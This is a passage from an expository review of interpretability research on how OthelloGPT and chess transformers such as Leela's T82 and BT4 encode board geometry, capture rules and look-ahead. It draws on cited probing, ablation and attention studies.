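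*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network gets around this. One neuron in the second layer becomes active when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the encoded contents of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The four squares run in a straight line from the edge to the centre, so the move often captures discs there. But the neuron responds only to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to who owns the discs, so it shifts the encoding the wrong way when one of them still belongs to the player about to move. Later layers correct the mistake, so in these cases the network settles on the right owner later than usual.

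*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) looks at more exact capture rules. Each rule specifies a direction and a number of discs, and holds if that many of "my" discs lie between the new disc and one of "yours". The relations between squares therefore matter first for working out who owns the discs and then for finding legal moves.

Researchers usually number the eight layers from 0 to 7. Layers 0 to 4 compute most of the model's representation of the board, and much of the computation that finds legal moves happens in layers 5 and 6.

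### Storing a line in the weights

The row of five squares showed that one neuron can detect a capture. A row of three makes it easier to see where the network stores the relation between the squares. Suppose c1 is empty, d1 is yours and e1 is mine. I can play c1, because my discs on c1 and e1 would then enclose yours on d1.

Suppose a network has a direction for "c1 is empty", with a reading of 1 if c1 is empty and 0 if it isn't. It also has a direction for the owner of d1 and another for the owner of e1, each with a reading of 1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty. All three directions are orthogonal, as in Code A. A neuron adds the c1 reading, subtracts the d1 reading, adds the e1 reading and subtracts 2. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero.

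| c1 | d1 | e1 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yours | mine | 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| empty | mine | mine | 1 − 1 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| empty | empty | mine | 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| empty | yours | yours | 1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| yours | yours | mine | 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The neuron becomes active only when c1 is a legal move along this line, and its output weights can then raise the score for c1. The three directions don't show that the squares are neighbours, so the line is encoded only in which directions the neuron gives weight to. Training could just as easily have produced a neuron that reads c1, h8 and e1, but that neuron wouldn't have helped to predict moves.

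A board-like arrangement would make this neuron's computation harder. If the owner directions for d1 and e1 had a cosine similarity of 0.6, the signals for "yours" on d1 and "mine" on e1 would partly cancel. With the same weights, the two squares would contribute 0.8 to the total instead of 2, and the neuron would not activate. The network could compensate with different weights, but those weights would have to counteract the effect of the arrangement.

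The weights can contain a map of the board even when the codes for all 64 squares are orthogonal. In one such network, with one neuron for each of the 960 capturing patterns, 30 neurons take input from both d1 and e1, 12 from both a1 and b1, 8 from both d1 and h1, and only 2 from both a1 and h1. No neuron takes input from both a1 and b3, which are a knight's move apart. Counting shared neurons therefore shows which squares share a line and gives some information about the distance between them.

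A similar count would be feasible for OthelloGPT, since Singh and colleagues have already compared each neuron's input weights with the probe directions for every square to find which squares the neuron reads most strongly. The result would be messier. A real neuron often combines several lines that lead to the same move, so two squares could share a neuron without being on the same line.

### Extracting rules from neurons

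In November 2025, Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which predicts a number using a series of yes-or-no tests. The tests could concern the contents of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move had flipped. They limited each tree to four tests in a row and trained it on data from 6,000 games.

They then followed the paths through each tree that ended in high activation. Each path is a list of conditions that must all hold. For example, one path might require C0 to be empty, D1 to be yours and E2 to be mine, which is a capture along a diagonal (this labelling numbers columns from 0). The neuron's full rule is that at least one of these paths applies.

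In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%) with an R² above 0.7, so up to 30% of the variation in those neurons' activations could remain unexplained. The trees did better than two simpler methods, a weighted sum of a few features and a standard algorithm for learning rules.

Because the trees are limited to four questions, they probably miss some rules. A capture that encloses three discs depends on five squares, so a tree can't represent it exactly. Of the 960 capturing patterns, 428 involve more than four squares. These patterns are harder to satisfy and so should be rarer in play, but describing a neuron that detects several patterns might also take more than four questions.

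Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other neurons may take part in computations spread over many neurons, which a separate tree for each neuron would miss. The neurons that the trees describe poorly could therefore be part of a general mechanism for finding lines on the board.

To check the rules, the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network's predictions stayed accurate. When the researchers instead removed those neurons or fixed each one at its average activation, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

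A finer test targeted individual lines. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns that would make the move legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other one was. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the middle 4-by-4 block:

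| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Targeted pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Positions where it fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Positions where it fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Positions where it fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect is 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted pattern. This matches the results at the two strictest thresholds, but the average fall in probability was only twice as large. In about two-thirds of the positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even with its neurons switched off. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

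Even so, this is the most direct evidence about where the relations between squares are stored. It shows that OthelloGPT detects different lines to the same square with partly separate sets of neurons, since damaging a single shared mechanism should have affected both patterns about equally.

### A bag of heuristics or a model of the board

Lin and colleagues argue that OthelloGPT computes the board and the legal moves with many independent heuristics (rules of thumb that are often right but can fail), each tied to a small part of the board. They call this their best guess and don't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

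For legal moves, they found 610 neurons that each detect a group of capturing patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns counted. Coverage rises to 90.6% if the threshold is lowered to 0.9 and neurons don't have to be specific to one move. The total of 1,036 seems to include 76 patterns for playing on the four centre squares, which are never empty. Without those, neurons that meet the looser criteria would cover almost every pattern that can occur.

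Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so the computation is spread over many neurons. In layer 7, switching one off raised the probability by 15 points. The researchers think the layer 7 neurons help even out the probabilities, because in random games every legal move is equally likely.

The description "bag of heuristics" is best supported for the rules that build the board. The A4 rule is a shortcut that ignores which player owns the discs, and Lin and colleagues report that it doesn't generalize to the same shape elsewhere on the board. If the network applied the same concept of a line across the board, it should use this shortcut everywhere or nowhere.

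One reader commented on the post that an algorithm run in parallel would look just like this. A typical program for finding legal moves uses nested loops to go through each square and each direction, stepping along the line. This produces a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if the computer made them all at once. The reader suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If so, they might count as an algorithm after all.

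The 960 capturing patterns pass this test, but so would any complete and correct list of them, because the rules of Othello are short. The test is more informative about details that the rules don't determine, such as whether the neurons for row 2 use the same weights as those for row 1, shifted by one row, or use different shortcuts. The A4 rule suggests different shortcuts, at least in the early layers.

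Another reply is that a more general solution may not be any simpler. A transformer has to check all the squares in a single pass, so even a rule about relative positions would need a copy for each place it applies. Storing every line separately could be close to the best this architecture can do. That is plausible for legal moves, where the list is short and exact. If so, finding such a list is little evidence of what a network would learn if it had fewer neurons or had never seen some of the lines.

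Whether local rules amount to a model of the board also depends on how such a model is defined. *MetaOthello* adopts a definition of a world model as an internal representation from which the current state can be reconstructed. OthelloGPT meets this definition regardless of how it computes legal moves. But the definition doesn't cover board geometry, since a list of what is on each of the 64 squares is enough to reconstruct the state.

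*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines a model more broadly, to include both the activations and the pathways through which they affect the predicted moves. On this view, the pattern neurons are part of OthelloGPT's model of Othello, and their weights supply the geometry. This definition seems better for a board game, because a record of the discs can't be used to find legal moves without the lines that connect them.

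If the network stores its rules separately, it could encode the board correctly and still predict an illegal move because one rule fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) reports errors of this kind in networks trained on game records. The researchers searched for move sequences that would make the networks predict illegal moves. Most of the illegal moves predicted were also illegal on the board that a probe read from the same activations, so the probe's board was more accurate than the prediction. Training a network to support a board probe as well as predict moves barely reduced its errors.

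The paper takes this as evidence of a weak causal link between the encoded board and the predicted move. A faulty rule applied to a correct board would also produce these results. Faulty rules may be the better explanation for OthelloGPT, since edits to its encoded board control its moves, but the paper didn't compare the two explanations. Under either one, these errors don't meet the condition that, if a model represents the board's contents, its mistaken moves should often come from mistakes in the encoded board.

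### Late in the game

Nanda and colleagues found weaker evidence that OthelloGPT relies on the board in the second half of a game. If the network computes moves from the board, the board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also looked for the earliest layer at which the network's final weighted sum, applied to that layer, gave its highest scores to exactly the legal moves.

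From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. The researchers suggest that the network has simpler ways to find legal moves at this stage. Few squares are still empty, and each is increasingly likely to be legal, so it might be enough to check whether an empty square is on the edge or surrounded by discs.

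Lin and colleagues found neurons that could support such shortcuts. These "clock neurons" respond mainly to how many moves have been played, whatever those moves were. The count is useful because corners cannot be played in the first few moves but are often legal near the end.

The comparison of layers may exaggerate the decline, because a network can find the legal moves without getting all 64 squares right. Correctly encoding every line that leads to an empty square is enough, but the test counts the board as unfinished if any square is wrong. Nanda and colleagues saw similar trends with versions of the test that didn't require a perfect board. They conclude that several circuits probably work in parallel, and that the one using the board remains active, since editing the encoded board still controls the network's moves late in the game.

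The network encodes even squares that have no effect on the next move, although the direct pressure to predict that move favors only the squares that matter for it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this encoding to two indirect effects of training. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something now because it will help predict later moves. The other is circuit sharing, in which the network keeps a computation because it is useful in other positions.

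### Same board, different history

A network that predicts from the board should treat two move histories alike if they lead to the same position, because the legal continuations are identical. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test that needs no probes and applies it to both versions of OthelloGPT that Li and colleagues had released.

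The compression test takes two games that reach the same board. The network continues the first game to the end 30 times, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%. It fails the test if it gives any of those moves a probability of 1% or less when they follow the second game instead.

The distinction test uses two different boards, with some continuations legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts only from the board where they are legal. Precision is the share of continuations accepted by the network from only one board that are in fact legal from only that board.

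Finally, the researchers let the network play whole games but sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one, which they called a detour. They then counted how many games contained only legal moves.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
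| Legal games, 10% random detours | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Legal games, 10% detours to the network's least likely legal move | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The compression test is very strict. If each continuation lasts about 50 moves, 30 continuations contain about 1,500 predictions. A network whose predictions matched 99.9% of the time, with mismatches occurring at random, would pass only about 22% of the time. A score of 0.98 is therefore strong evidence that the version trained on random games predicts from the board and hardly at all from the order of play. For the same reason, a score of 0.00 doesn't show that the championship version doesn't use the board.

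Detours do more damage to the version trained on expert games. Replacing 1% of its moves with random legal ones cut the share of legal games from 100% to 66%. Expert games rarely contain poor moves, so even a few detours take the network to positions unlike those in its training data. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with taxi routes through Manhattan, where networks trained on random walks learned more of the street map than networks trained on shortest paths.

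A bag of heuristics can pass all these tests if it covers enough cases. Researchers found the separate pattern neurons in the version trained on random games. That network's coherence shows that its rules work together well, but not whether it has a general notion of a line.

### What the network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied what a trained network learns easily. They trained their own 12-layer transformer on Othello games, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, then looked at how the network labelled other move sequences.

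If the network had learned to generalize by board, it should give the same label to sequences that reach the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the network scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had made the network no better at treating the same board alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

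The researchers then split the pairs of different boards by whether they allowed the same next moves. The network scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same, so it seemed to group boards by their legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* confirms this bias and traces it to the direct pressure to predict the next move.

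The test has a weakness, though, because it counts generalization between similar boards as a failure to tell them apart. Two boards that differ by one disc should have similar activation vectors in any code that gives each square its own directions, so a network that learned a label for one would naturally give the same label to the other. Such generalization is one of the main benefits of a group code. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could explain part of the gap between 0.625 and 0.458. All the sequences came from 10-move openings that led to a single board, so many of the positions must have been similar.

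The same paper reports results that are more favorable to an encoded board. The researchers trained networks on three new questions about each position, with and without earlier training on Othello moves. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Question | Without earlier training | With earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
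| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues stress that architectures that scored better on their first test also tended to do better here. But learning to predict moves clearly helped the transformer answer questions about the board, even though its score for telling boards apart had fallen.

The question about the two halves could be used to test whether a network's codes for the squares are arranged like the board. If they are, the squares in the top half should share some directions, and a network should need fewer examples to learn that half than to learn a random set of 32 squares. In a network with Code A, the top half is one set of 32 directions, no easier to learn than any other. Neighbouring discs often have the same colour, which could also make either half easier to learn, so researchers would need to run the same comparison on artificial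 activations that use Code A.

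## Chess networks that are given the 64 squares

OthelloGPT has to fit all 64 squares into one activation vector. The strongest chess networks receive the position itself, and many keep a separate vector for each square from the first layer to the last. This design solves the binding problem in advance, because the input for a bishop on d4 goes into the d4 vector. The network still needs a way to relate squares to one another. Those relations can lie in how information moves between the 64 vectors, and the network's designers may have built some of them in.

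### What each design supplies

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero uses the same method. Most of the research below examines Leela's networks without the search.

AlphaZero's network is convolutional. Each layer computes a square's new values from a small window around it, typically 3 by 3 squares, and applies the same weights to every window. The design therefore builds in which squares are adjacent. Information travels one square per layer, so it needs seven layers to get from a1 to h8. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue that this design suits Go better than chess, where distant pieces affect each other more often. They add that AlphaZero's developers had raised the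 same concern.

A square-token network is a transformer with one token per square. Its attention heads can connect any two squares in a single layer, but attention alone treats the 64 tokens as an unordered set. Designers have to add information about position. Monroe and Chalmers compared three ways of doing so, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, added another, the geometric attention bias:

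| Design | What it supplies about the squares | What training has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Which squares touch | Longer lines |
| Absolute embedding | A separate learned vector for each square | Every relation between squares |
| Relative bias | The row and column gaps between two squares | Which gaps matter |
| Shaw encoding | Adjustable vectors for the relation between two squares | What those vectors contain |
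| Geometric attention bias | An adjustable value for every pair of squares, which can change with the position | Which pairs matter, and when |

The input to T82, one of Leela's networks, describes the board's geometry more explicitly. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it includes 64 binary values for each square, marking which squares at least one type of piece could reach from there in one move. For a1, the marked squares are the 21 a queen could reach and the two a knight could reach.

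These lists already reflect some of the board's geometry. The list for a1 has a cosine similarity of 0.56 to the list for b2, 0.51 to a2, 0.35 to h8 and 0.30 to h7. The list for h8 is more similar to a1's than the list for h7 is, because h8 shares a diagonal with a1. A board-like arrangement in T82's later activations would therefore be weak evidence that the network had learned it.

T82's input also labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's, and a final step removes illegal moves from its output. OthelloGPT had to learn whose pieces were whose and which moves were legal. Because of the final step, T82 would play only legal moves even if it hadn't learned how pieces move.

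### How attention can encode a bishop's move

For each pair of squares i and j, an attention head computes a score:

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

The head computes the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ, each a list of d numbers, as weighted sums of the entries in the vectors for squares i and j. The bias bᵢⱼ is an optional term for that pair of squares. A softmax turns the scores for square i into weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average information from all the squares and adds the result to the vector for square i.

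A bishop on d4 can reach 13 squares on an empty board. In a network with only absolute embeddings, each square starts with its own vector and no stated relation to the others. The board has 15 diagonals in each direction, and the query and key weights can turn each square's vector into a list of 30 numbers, with a 1 for each of the two diagonals through that square. The lists for d4 and h8 have a dot product of 1 because they share a diagonal, while those for d4 and d5 have a dot product of 0. This is Code B turned by 45 degrees. The list fits into a single head because the heads in T82 use 32 numbers for each query and key.

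The squares' vectors could still be orthogonal, as in Code A, because the query and key weights encode the diagonals. The connection between d4 and h8 would then appear in the head's attention weights but not in a comparison of their vectors.

In this version, d4 gets a score of 2 with itself because it shares both of its own diagonals. If the weights make every score four times as large, d4 gives 80% of its attention to itself and only 1.5% to each square the bishop can reach. A relative bias avoids this problem. Each head learns 225 numbers, one for every combination of row gap and column gap. If the bias is 4 when the two gaps are equal in size and not zero, and 0 otherwise, and the queries and keys add nothing, d4 gives 93% of its attention to the 13 squares the bishop can reach, or about 7.2% to each. The distant h8 gets as much as the neighbouring e5. If the opponent's king stands on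 h8, its signal reaches d4's vector in one layer, and later neurons can combine it with the signal for the bishop.

A relative bias also makes diagonals in different parts of the board use the same bias values, so a network with this design could apply what it learned on one diagonal to another that was rare in training. Such transfer would be strong evidence of a general notion of a line in OthelloGPT, but it is weaker evidence here because the designer built much of the generalization into the network.

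Many position schemes for text and images make attention fade with distance. Suppose the attention score falls by 1 for each king's step. The square a1 then gives h8 about 1/400 of the attention it gives b2, although a bishop on a1 attacks both squares on an empty board. It gives a2 and b2 equal attention, although the bishop can't reach a2. Monroe and colleagues criticize an earlier chess transformer by Ruoss and colleagues for a more severe version of this problem. That network numbered the squares in a single line, with opposite corners at the two ends, so its position scheme weakened the connection between those corners the most.

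None of these fixed patterns accounts for pieces in the way. With a pawn on f6, the bishop on d4 can't reach g7 or h8. The attention score for d4 and h8 depends on the vectors for those two squares, so an earlier layer would have to write information about the pawn into one of them. The geometric attention bias instead compresses the whole position into a short summary, which it uses to mix learned 64-by-64 tables into a bias for each head. This bias can weaken long lines when pawns block the board. T82 already used this method under an earlier name, smolgen, according to an announcement reposted by Jung (2026) in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*.

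### What the schemes add to playing strength

Both papers trained small networks that differed mainly in their position scheme. Move accuracy below is how often a network's top move matched the training target. The targets came from games that stronger versions of Leela, using search, played against themselves. Elo is the standard rating scale for chess.

| Scheme | Move accuracy, 2024 | Move accuracy, 2026 | Puzzles solved, 2026 | Elo, 2026 |
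|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute embedding | 57.4% | 56.6% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Relative bias | 58.2% | 57.5% | 63.2% | 40 |
| Shaw encoding | 59.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Geometric attention bias | not tested | 58.5% | 64.2% | 83 |

The Elo figures have an 18-point margin of error. An 83-point lead means an expected score of about 62% against the network with absolute embeddings. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that doubling a network of this size raises move accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, so the Shaw encoding improved accuracy slightly more than doubling the network would. A smaller network with the geometric attention bias matched the one with absolute embeddings using about two-thirds as many parameters.

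The gains depend on the task. When Monroe and colleagues trained networks to predict human players' moves, accuracy was 54.7% with the absolute embedding, 54.6% with the relative bias and 55.4% with the geometric attention bias. Encoding the gaps between squares, as the relative bias does, brought no measurable benefit on this task. The geometric attention bias's advantage doesn't come from geometry alone, because it also adapts to the position and, in the playing-strength test, adds about 9% to the parameter count.

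Neither paper's comparisons included a scheme that fades with distance. Monroe and colleagues' large network beat the one by Ruoss and colleagues while using much less computation, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to fading. The argument from opposite corners is convincing, but nobody has measured how much fading hurts an otherwise equal network.

I find the weakest scheme more informative than the strongest. The 2026 network with absolute embeddings received no coordinates and no list of possible moves, yet it solved 61% of the puzzles, so it must have learned many relations between squares from the games. The better schemes made this learning more efficient but weren't necessary for it.

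Switching from convolutions to transformers had a larger effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4, a later square-token network, plays 270 Elo points better than the project's strongest convolutional network when neither uses search. Monroe and colleagues found a similar gap of 278 points between their two networks, although the convolutional one used more computation. With search, the gap shrank to between 105 and 112 points. These results are consistent with the claim that convolutions handle long lines poorly, but the networks being compared differ in their whole architecture.

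### Attention that follows the pieces

In early interpretability work on strong chess networks, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to find human concepts in AlphaZero and track how it acquired them during training. Schut and colleagues later extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people didn't know but could learn. But a probe for a concept doesn't show how the network connects one square to another, and AlphaZero has no attention weights to inspect.

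In chess networks that take each square as a token, some attention heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues looked at T82's attention patterns in example positions and identified 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, out of 360. In Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, most heads follow the moves of some piece, and they usually keep the same pattern even when no piece of that type is left on the board. Distance has little effect on the attention weights. One head connects squares of the same colour, which Monroe and Chalmers suggest may help the network determine where bishops can go.

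A square-token network therefore doesn't need a single arrangement of the squares that suits every piece, because each head can store a different geometry.

Monroe and colleagues separated the two parts of the attention score in their network for predicting human moves. They took 30,000 positions and compared the pattern of scores from each square, once for the geometric bias and once for the query–key part:

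| Average correlation | Geometric bias | Query–key part |
|---|---|---|
| Same square in different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares in the same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

They conclude that the bias mostly carries geometry, while the query–key part responds to the current position. The figures alone don't establish this, because a fixed table of random numbers would also give each square a stable pattern unrelated to those of other squares. The maps of individual heads are better evidence. In one example, the bias for a rook on c1 highlights squares a rook's move away, while the query–key part highlights important pieces. Their sum highlights a pinned black knight on c5. In a related network, one head's bias covers many kinds of movement early in the game but mainly king moves near the end, when kings become more active.

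The designers gave the network a bias that can store relations between squares, but they did not put these chess moves into it. The network learned them during training.

### Features for coverage and square colour

An attention map shows where information could flow, but not what the head sends. Lin, Jin and colleagues (a different team from the one that described OthelloGPT's heuristics) studied both in BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They trained a sparse substitute for each layer. For MLP layers, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders and approximate what the layer computes from its input. For attention layers, they used a corresponding method that splits the heads into many simple units and shows which squares contribute to each unit's output.

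Each of BT4's 15 layers has 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 attention features, about 490,000 in total. Only 30 of each type are active on a square at once. Three chess players rated samples of features and single neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responded to something recognizable. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. BT4 therefore seems to encode information in groups of neurons, as OthelloGPT does.

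The researchers sorted features they could interpret into seven groups: detecting pieces, marking the start or end of a move, evaluating the position, captures, tactics, spatial relations and piece movement. They wrote a rule for each of 21 examples and measured how well it matched the feature's activity. Six of them belong to the groups for spatial relations and piece movement, including two for the bishop:

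| Squares where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the player's king | 100% | 54.9% |
| A knight's move from the player's knight | 100% | 61.3% |
| Within reach of the player's bishop (layer 7) | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| Within reach of the player's bishop (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Covered by an opposing rook along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The same colour as the square of the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

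Half the board has the same colour as the king's square, so a precision of 100% is unlikely to be chance. But the colour feature is active on only about one in twelve of the squares that fit the rule, so it probably responds to something more specific than the rule. The researchers chose which examples to list, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

Lin and colleagues tested several features in one position. White can give checkmate by moving the queen to h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it. BT4 gives the checkmate a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. In layers 1, 7 and 8 (counting from 0), features on h7 receive information from d3. When the researchers cut the link from d3 to h7 in all three layers, the probability of the checkmate fell to 23.4%.

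The Othello studies lack a test like this, which breaks a relation between two squares but leaves the contents of both in place. However, the fall in probability is modest and comes from a single position. A stronger edit brought the probability down to 0.7%, but it subtracted twice each feature's contribution, which reverses the signal instead of removing it.

Another edit changed which squares BT4 encoded a rook as defending. A black rook on f7 covers g7, where a black knight blocks it from reaching h7. The researchers copied the coverage feature from g7 to h7, as though the rook also protected h7. The probability of the checkmate dropped to 9.3%, and features for attacking with the queen became weaker. This drop is consistent with the rules of chess, because a queen that the rook could capture would not give checkmate. The result shows that BT4 uses the encoded coverage, but not how it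 works out which squares a rook covers.

Monroe and colleagues trained a similar set of 8,192 features for each of two layers in their network, which predicts human moves. Some features correspond to local relations, such as an empty square next to a rook in the corner, or an opposing knight pinned by a bishop. The researchers describe 38 features, six of which they could not interpret. They chose these 38 by their place in an arbitrary order, which gives a fairer sample than choosing the best examples, but they didn't test whether changing the features affected the predicted moves.

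### Looking ahead along lines of movement

Jenner and colleagues' study of look-ahead provides the most extensive evidence that a chess network uses board relations. They tested whether T82 takes future moves into account without external search. They collected 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved but a much weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4.

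Researchers replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing those for the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to about 13%. The largest effect among the other squares was, on average, only enough to lower it from 50% to 37%. A probe could also identify the second move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

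The test most relevant to geometry used the piece-movement heads. If a rook was going to land on h4, for example, the researchers blocked information leaving h4 in all the rook heads, except to the rook's starting square. This should stop the network from working out what the rook would attack. In 60% of puzzles with further moves to come, the damage was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

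T82 therefore relies on links that match how a particular piece moves. The supplied list can't fully explain this, because it merges the moves of all the pieces. The network had to learn during training which lines belong to the rook and which to the bishop.

The puzzles were specially selected, and 83% of them begin with a piece moving to a square where the opponent immediately captures it. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, confirmed that the effects vary greatly with the type of puzzle. Cruz also found traces of later moves, up to the seventh counting both players, although the probe for the seventh move was only slightly informative. When Cruz disrupted the squares needed for one winning line, the network often switched to another.

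T82's earlier layers can also solve puzzles that its final output gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 such puzzles by applying the network's output step to its earlier layers, which shows what it would have played at each stage. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the last layers shifted towards safer moves. Pushing the activations away from safety recovered the solution in 71.7% of cases.

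This matters for the condition that errors in play should follow from errors in the representation. A network that misses a bishop's checkmate may have encoded the diagonal correctly but given the move a low probability for another reason. Lin and colleagues describe such a case in BT4. When they removed the feature for one of White's own pawns, the probability of the queen's checkmate on h7 rose from 28.8% to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board instead raised it to 91.7%.

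### Separating learned from supplied geometry

To see how much of the board's geometry each design builds in, suppose someone scrambled the 64 squares in the same way in every training game, relabelled the moves to match, and retrained each network. A convolutional network would do worse, because its windows would combine squares that don't touch. A network with relative biases would also do worse, because equal gaps would no longer mean equal moves. A network with absolute embeddings should do as well as before, because its squares start with arbitrary vectors. So should one with the geometric attention bias, which has a separate entry for every pair of squares. Any match with the real board in these last two designs must come from training.

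The findings then sort as follows:

| Finding | Where the geometry comes from |
|---|---|
| Squares keep their contents apart | Supplied by the 64 tokens |
| AlphaZero's layers combine neighbouring squares | Supplied by the convolutions |
| T82's starting vectors are similar for related squares | Supplied by the list of reachable squares |
| T82 has separate heads for knights, bishops and rooks | Partly supplied, but training separated the pieces |
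| Chessformer's biases follow rook and king moves | Learned |
| BT4 has features for bishop reach and rook coverage | Probably learned, since Lin and colleagues describe no list of moves in its input |
| The network with absolute embeddings solves 61% of puzzles | Learned, though its attention maps remain unpublished |

Lin and colleagues also found that, in the later layers, the features with the most influence on a move gather on its starting and landing squares. This may reflect BT4's output design rather than something the network learned about space, because BT4 computes the score for each move from those two squares alone. That design would push any successful network towards the same result.

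These networks provide the best evidence so far that training can produce relations between squares and that a network's moves depend on them. But the evidence concerns links between 64 vectors, one for each square, while OthelloGPT would have to arrange the squares within a single vector. OthelloGPT's attention connects moments in the game, and it can't use a head to send information from d4 to h8 on the current board because those squares have no separate vectors. An attention head in Leela that links squares a bishop could move between therefore doesn't directly support the claim that OthelloGPT arranges its square codes like a board.
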